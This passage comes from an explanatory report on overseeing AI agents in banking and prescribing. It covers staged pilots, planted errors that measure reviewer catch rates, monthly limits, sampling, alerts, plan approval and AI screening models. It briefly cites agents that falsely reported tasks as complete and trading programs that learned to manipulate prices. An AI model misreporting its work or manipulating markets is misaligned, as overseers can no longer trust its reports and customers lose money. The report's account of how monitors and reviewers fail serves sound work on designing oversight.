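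The state's conditions for the first step are weaker than they look. If physicians agreed with the AI on 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. The strength of the hard-stop condition depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only ten should have and the AI caught all ten, it could still miss up to about 26% of such patients in the long run. The adviser mentioned more than 10,000 cases that the company had tested beforehand. Those could provide much better evidence on hard stops, but not on how carefully physicians review prescriptions in the pilot.

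A high agreement rate can also reflect physicians deferring to the AI, because they review a prescription it has already proposed. A physician who approved everything unread would agree with it 100% of the time. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* partly addresses this. The office expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often human reviewers disagree with each other, along with the results that justified each change of stage. For example, if two physicians who decide separately agree on 85% of acne cases, 97% agreement with the AI would suggest that they are following it. Planting some wrong prescriptions would test this more directly.

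The state's answers include no figures for moving from the second stage to the third. By then, the weekly check-ins will have provided information that no physician had when the AI wrote the prescription, such as whether the treatment helped. A sensible condition for moving to the third stage would combine these outcomes with the share of prescriptions that a physician would have stopped.

Utah has already had to correct one of its conditions for an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. The state originally required 250 prescriptions in total before the pilot could advance, but now requires 250 within each group of medications. This is a clear improvement,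 because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure drugs are little evidence that the AI renews antidepressants correctly. The refund bank should likewise count duplicate fees and misdirected transfers separately.

The bank's own error sample left an error rate of 3% possible, so the bank could begin by letting the agent pay refunds of only up to 140 euros on its own. A limit of 200 euros requires an error rate below about 2.1%. If the true rate is 2%, the bank would have to check roughly 37,000 refunds to show that it is below 2.1%, which would take 740 days at 50 a day. If the committee wants the higher limit sooner, it will have to accept some uncertainty, and the minutes should record that it did.

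Utah also requires the company to tell the state within 24 hours of a serious adverse event, pause autonomous prescribing and return to physician review of every prescription. The refund bank doesn't have the 40 reviewers to do the same, so it would have to pause most of the agent's work.

### Figures that force a decision

After release, the risk committee needs a short monthly report. Each figure should have a limit, and the committee should agree before the first report what will happen if that limit is crossed. Otherwise members will discuss a bad figure, ask for more information and see it again next month. The limits below are again placeholders and assume that the bank plants 40 errors a month.

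| Figure | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Fewer than 22 of the month's 40 planted errors | Employees settle large refunds by hand until the product owner finds the cause |
| Overrides | Handlers change fewer than 1% or more than 4% of held refunds | Colleagues recheck a sample, and the committee confirms or lowers the refund limit |
| Queue length | More than 200 refunds waiting when a shift starts | The bank adds reviewers or gives the agent fewer complaints |
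| Expired requests | More than 20 in a month | The agent gets no new kinds of complaint until staffing improves |
| Stop drills | One failure, or a quarter without a drill | The agent pays nothing until a repeat drill succeeds |
| Incidents | One payment without a required approval | The agent pays nothing until the independent risk function accepts an explanation |

The limit of 22 is well below 70% of the 40 planted errors because results from so small a sample vary by chance. A team that catches 75% of errors would almost never fall below the limit, while a team whose catch rate had dropped to 50% would fall below it in about two months out of three. A smaller decline would take longer to show up, so the committee should also see the total for the past five months, which covers 200 planted errors.

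The product owner can improve some of these figures without improving oversight. If she raises the refund limit, the queue shrinks and fewer requests expire. The report should therefore include the number of held refunds and every change to the triggers since the previous month.

### What the auditor can prove

An auditor who receives 4,000 complete approval records has excellent evidence that the reviews took place, but almost none about whether such reviews stop wrong payments. Only known errors and later checks can show whether they do.

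Published methods for checking compliance tend to concentrate on the first. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into 66 ways of verifying a system. Some are "controls", which concern procedures, documents and safeguards, and others are "tests", which measure how a system behaves. All seven checks on human oversight are controls.

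Four of the seven matter most for the refund bank: whether a person can take over at any time, whether operators are able to supervise and intervene, whether the organisation has documented its oversight, and whether tamper-evident logs record what the system did. The other three cover users' consent, their preferences and their ability to switch AI functions on or off. None of the seven measures the share of errors that operators catch. An auditor could check whether operators are able to supervise and intervene by watching them work through planted errors, but could also mark this as met after reading their job descriptions.

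Buscemi and colleagues apply their list to a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. For oversight, they note that engineers can override the system's decisions during development and verify its outputs before these are used in final decisions. This shows that engineers can review the system's work, but not how many false alarms or missed attacks they would notice. The system itself, by contrast, was tested with simulated heavy traffic and synthetic attacks.

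The list does include tests of this kind under technical robustness, such as stress tests, adversarial tests and deliberately introduced faults in conditions close to live use. The bank can apply the same methods to the approval step by overloading the queue, cutting the connection during a payment or planting a wrong refund. These tests could be added to the list, since its developers want others to extend it. They also regard controls and tests as complementary. Controls are still needed because a catch rate means little if the bank can't show which handlers took the test and on which version of the screen.

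The auditor should therefore get the approval records together with the planted cases and their correct answers, the results for each type of error, the drill logs, and the decisions made after each limit was crossed. She should also write some of the planted cases herself, because the product owner wants the agent to stay in service and could easily write errors that everybody will catch.

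## Oversight without approval of each action

The refund agent makes 1,800 small payments a day that nobody approves, because the 35 extra reviewers would cost more than they saved. Some agents can't wait for approval even if the firm would pay for it. A trading agent that waits two minutes for a person may find that the price has moved. An agent that reconciles accounts overnight may stop to ask a question at one in the morning and do nothing until somebody arrives at eight.

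Customers' own AI agents may add to the volume, since an agent could easily dispute every fee on a bank statement. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants firms to prepare for customers who deal with them through such agents, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026).

### What British firms let agents do

The Bank of England and the FCA published the fourth edition of their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions on agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

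Most firms (80%) used agents to help people decide, and 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules. That was about twice the share with agents that needed human approval for certain actions (22%). Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement. The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm could report several kinds of agent.

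Even including plans for the following year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, so the refund bank would be unusual. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times.

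The sample is small and the firms reported on themselves. Of these firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. This is a little worrying, because a firm that lets agents act within rules without monitoring what they do can't tell whether the rules work.

Surveys define "conditional autonomy" differently. The vendor Cognetryx describes one in which 33% of respondents gave agents "conditional autonomy", meaning that the agent acts alone within set limits. In the British survey, the term means that some actions need approval, so the 33% and the 22% are not comparable.

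### Limits set in advance

A firm can decide beforehand what an agent may do and have software enforce the decision. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The product owner can turn that inventory into limits on tools, accounts and amounts, and should give each limit an expiry date. Otherwise, the limits from a three-month pilot may still apply two years later.

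Limits on what agents can do may not prevent harm that nobody thought of. Many agents can also do damage together even if each stays within its limits. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined this risk in November. The committee was concerned about agents at different institutions responding to similar information or to each other.

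Suppose 20 investment funds each let an agent sell up to 10 million euros of the same bond per day. If all the agents react to the same bad news, they may try to sell 200 million euros of it within minutes. The price collapses, but no fund's risk committee finds a breach. 凤凰网 also describes a simulation from the Wharton School in which trading programs that didn't communicate gradually came to manipulate prices by responding repeatedly to each other's trades.

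Having a person at each fund approve its sales wouldn't solve this, because each person would see only one fund's sales. Somebody who can see the whole market, such as an exchange or a supervisor, would have to limit total sales. The FCA's *Mills Review* expects risks to shift from harm within a single firm towards system-wide harm as firms and consumers delegate more to AI.

### Checking a sample afterwards

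A person can check a random sample of finished actions. The refund bank already checks 50 small refunds a day to estimate the agent's error rate, but this sample is less useful for finding rare faults. If a fault affects five of the 1,800 small refunds each day, a sample of 50 has only about a 13% chance of including one of them. On average, it would take more than a week for one to appear in the sample, and by then the agent would have made nearly 40 such errors. If the fault affected 90 refunds a day, the chance of sampling one on the first day would be over 90%. In either case, the checker would still have to recognise the error.

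Having people check a sample of cases suits errors that do little harm, are fairly common and can be corrected later. A bank that uses sampling has to specify how many cases people check, how soon they check them, and how many errors will lower the system's limit or stop it. Software should draw the sample, because a product owner who chose the cases could favour easy ones.

The bank also has to decide what counts as one case. Suppose the agent tends to offer smaller refunds to customers who write in a second language. A checker who reads one refund at a time may find every amount defensible. To notice the pattern, she needs to compare groups of customers, which requires a larger sample and customer data that the bank may not be allowed to use freely.

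### Alerts that call a person

With alerts, a person gets involved only when a signal crosses a threshold. This saves a lot of work if the signal is accurate, but even a decent signal produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of the 1,800 small refunds, or 36 a day, are wrong. An alert that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the correct refunds would go off about 117 times a day, and three quarters of those alerts would be false. After a few weeks, the staff might well start dismissing alerts unread. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more errors.

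Speed is the other difficulty. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, cited "the ability for something to be done at pace" as a reason agents bring new risks (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). If an agent makes one transfer a second and a person needs five minutes to open an alert, understand it and press stop, the agent will make 300 more transfers in the meantime.

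The software can instead pause activity first and then ask a person to review it. Pausing the whole agent 117 times a day would be impractical, so the bank might pause only the flagged refund and reserve a full stop for stronger signals, such as a sudden doubling of the average payment. Someone must be on duty to respond whenever the agent is running. Engineers should also send test alerts regularly, because a day without alerts could mean that the alarm is broken.

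### Approving the plan

Some work consists of many similar actions that a person can judge together. Suppose the bank discovers that it mistakenly charged 9,400 customers a 12-euro fee. An agent finds the accounts and proposes to return 112,800 euros in total. An employee can examine the criterion for choosing the accounts, look at some examples and approve the whole plan, instead of approving each of the 9,400 payments. Users of Anthropic's coding agent also reject plans far more often than single permission requests, which may mean that people take plans more seriously.

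Approving a plan achieves little if the agent can still do something else. The payment program has to store the approved accounts, the amount for each and the total, and reject any payment outside them. If the agent finds that 300 customers have closed their accounts, it must submit a revised plan for approval. Nobody can list the steps beforehand for less predictable work, such as investigating a suspected fraud. A plan to "contact relevant parties and take appropriate action" leaves almost every decision to the agent.

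Approving a plan also concentrates the risk in one decision. If the criterion wrongly includes customers who owed the fee, one careless approval releases thousands of wrong payments. The bank could have an employee check the agent's first 50 payments before it makes the rest.

### AI systems that screen actions

A second AI system can examine every action and pass the doubtful ones to a person. The evidence for this is fairly good, at least for clearly dangerous actions, since Anthropic's screening model stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did. The people at the refund bank would then decide the doubtful cases and oversee the screening system.

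The screen's threshold determines how many errors go through unseen and how many cases reach a person. The product owner shouldn't set it alone, because she would be tempted to loosen it whenever the queue grew. The risk committee could decide that the screen may miss at most 10% of planted errors, and the independent risk function could approve a threshold that meets this limit. If that threshold sent staff more cases than they could handle, the committee would have to choose between hiring people, accepting more errors and giving the agent less work.

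Reviewers who see only the flagged cases can't know what the screen lets through, so someone outside the product team has to check a sample of the unflagged actions and plant errors among them. They should repeat the test when the supplier changes either model, since a screen that detected the old agent's mistakes may not detect the new one's.

The two systems may also share a weakness, particularly if one supplier provides both. 凤凰网 reports that in the British survey, third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth. Evidently some of those firms were also among the 81% that relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. A bank that gets both its agent and its screen from one company could end up relying on that company's assurance that the screen catches the agent's errors.

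If different managers own the agent and the screen, each can blame the other for a wrong payment, so one senior manager should answer for the combined result. According to Albu, the FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible even when a third party supplied the system. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) warns that firms that keep the term "human in the loop" without meaningful human oversight shift the risk to whatever replaces that oversight, including AI that monitors AI. This is a good reason to describe a screened agent as screened and to report how often the screen is wrong.

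### Anticipatory oversight

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in a philosophical account of how a person can control an agent without watching each step. Its example is an agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. The agent declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a scheduling conflict or a peripheral topic. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern, but she can't see it from any single refusal.

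Oversight is "reactive" when a person intervenes in response to what the agent does, either case by case or after looking at overall patterns. Baum and colleagues argue that the limits of reactive oversight are structural, so better training or more attentive reviewers wouldn't remove them. The leader loses the benefit of having an agent if she approves every reply, but if she looks only at patterns, she may not discover the harm until the students have already gone without supervision.

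The first half of this argument applies less well to agents that take only a few consequential actions. The refund bank holds a tenth of its payments for approval and still gets most of the benefit. Baum and colleagues want to keep such approvals and add an earlier stage, in which the person who delegates the work (the "principal") writes down the conditions under which the agent acts.

This document, which they call a normative agenda, has four kinds of content:

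- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which come first when they conflict
- boundaries on its actions, tools, data and contacts
- considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as the leader's commitment to her students
- triggers for handing a case back to a person

The leader doesn't have to think of everything at the start. She reads the agent's work across many cases, notices what she left out, and revises the agenda. After the week of declined meetings, for instance, she might add that requests for supervision take priority over those from journalists. Baum and colleagues describe this as a spiral of specification, operation and inspection, because each round should improve the agenda.

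Overseeing an agent without approving each action requires an agenda that can express reasons and exceptions, records that let a person compare long stretches of the agent's work with the agenda, and a way for changes to reach the agent quickly and reliably. Software can enforce a boundary such as "never forward unpublished manuscripts" from outside the agent. Considerations such as "supervision matters" are the most useful addition to ordinary limits, but they are also the least certain to work because following them depends largely on the model's judgement.

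Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet the three demands, and cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when they weren't. They conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on meeting these demands, and nobody can meet them yet, firms should delay using it.

By default, the principal, who is usually on the deployer's side, must answer for harm within the scope of her role. This applies even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the opportunity to take precautions beforehand. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability". It means the neglected student may demand an explanation, and the leader must justify the agenda, excuse its gaps or apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

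If she wrote a reasonable agenda and inspected the results properly, but the technology failed to follow the agenda, the provider is accountable. Sometimes both she and the provider are accountable, and neither can reduce their share by blaming the other. The account doesn't settle the separate question of who pays compensation.

Baum and colleagues also consider their approach compatible with Article 14, though it is disputed how well that article fits agents. They leave open whether writing an agenda could modify the system so much that the deployer takes on the provider's legal duties, a question a bank's lawyers would want answered.

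The account covers one person who supervises one or more agents. It excludes agents that negotiate with each other, oversight shared by several people, and principals that are institutions. The refund bank falls outside this scope because it is an institution, and a committee, a risk function and a product owner each wrote part of its rules. The bank could still use the cycle of writing, inspecting and revising, but it would have to work out for itself who is responsible for which part.

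### Accountability and the power to intervene

Alexander reports that the Bank of England and FSB officials who questioned the human in the loop in May 2026 similarly considered checking outputs one by one an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would for a process without AI. Banks have long handled ordinary software this way. For example, a manager is responsible for the system that calculates interest, without anyone approving each calculation.

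The officials also had practical reasons. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, industry participants had told the Bank in February that generative and agentic systems were straining traditional methods of validation and control. The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. According to Albu, the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need, in real time and under stress.

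Others would keep human approval for acts that are irreversible or affect people's rights. Singapore's framework for agents recommends it for irreversible actions. Many of the speakers' remarks at a Bloomberg event this autumn suggested a similar view, though Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, asked how long firms would keep a human in the loop. The best argument for approval is that accountability mostly works afterwards. A manager can explain why the bank wrongly froze an account, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. Customers seem to care about this too, since people in the FCA's consumer research became less willing to use AI as its autonomy increased.

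Critics fear that accountability on its own only determines whom to blame. If the head of complaints answers for the refund agent but can't stop it or refuse a new model, the bank can dismiss her after a bad month and keep the same agent. If a regulator can penalise her, the distinction between answering for the agent and being blamed for it doesn't help her much. The Star reported that British regulators intend to use the rules on senior managers to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing.

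The critics object to accountability without power, which a bank can address. The head of complaints should be able to lower the agent's limits, refuse a new version, stop the payments and get more reviewers. She also needs the sampling results early enough to use those powers. If the bank won't give her these, it should name someone who already has them as the accountable person.

Most of these positions are compatible if different actions can receive different oversight. The officials objected to relying on checks of individual outputs to manage a whole process, which doesn't rule out holding particular actions for approval. The FSB itself asked for approval triggers in its final guidance in October. Within the limits the committee set, an accountable manager can require a person to approve large refunds and serious refusals, and let the rest run under caps, samples and alerts. Baum and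 colleagues' triggers for handing cases back would also fit this arrangement. It would conflict only with the views that a person should approve everything or that naming a manager makes approval unnecessary.

Actions that are both urgent and hard to undo remain difficult to oversee without approving each one. An instant transfer abroad loses its purpose if it waits an hour for approval, and checking a sample of transfers afterwards finds errors only once the money has gone. The bank can cap such transfers at an amount it can afford to lose. The harm is harder to cap when an agent blocks a customer's account within seconds because of suspected fraud. The bank could make the block temporary and have an employee review it within the hour, but a short block isn't automatically lawful, since the Dutch fine against Uber also covered temporary deactivations. For now, most of the British firms surveyed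 avoid the problem by not giving agents such tasks.
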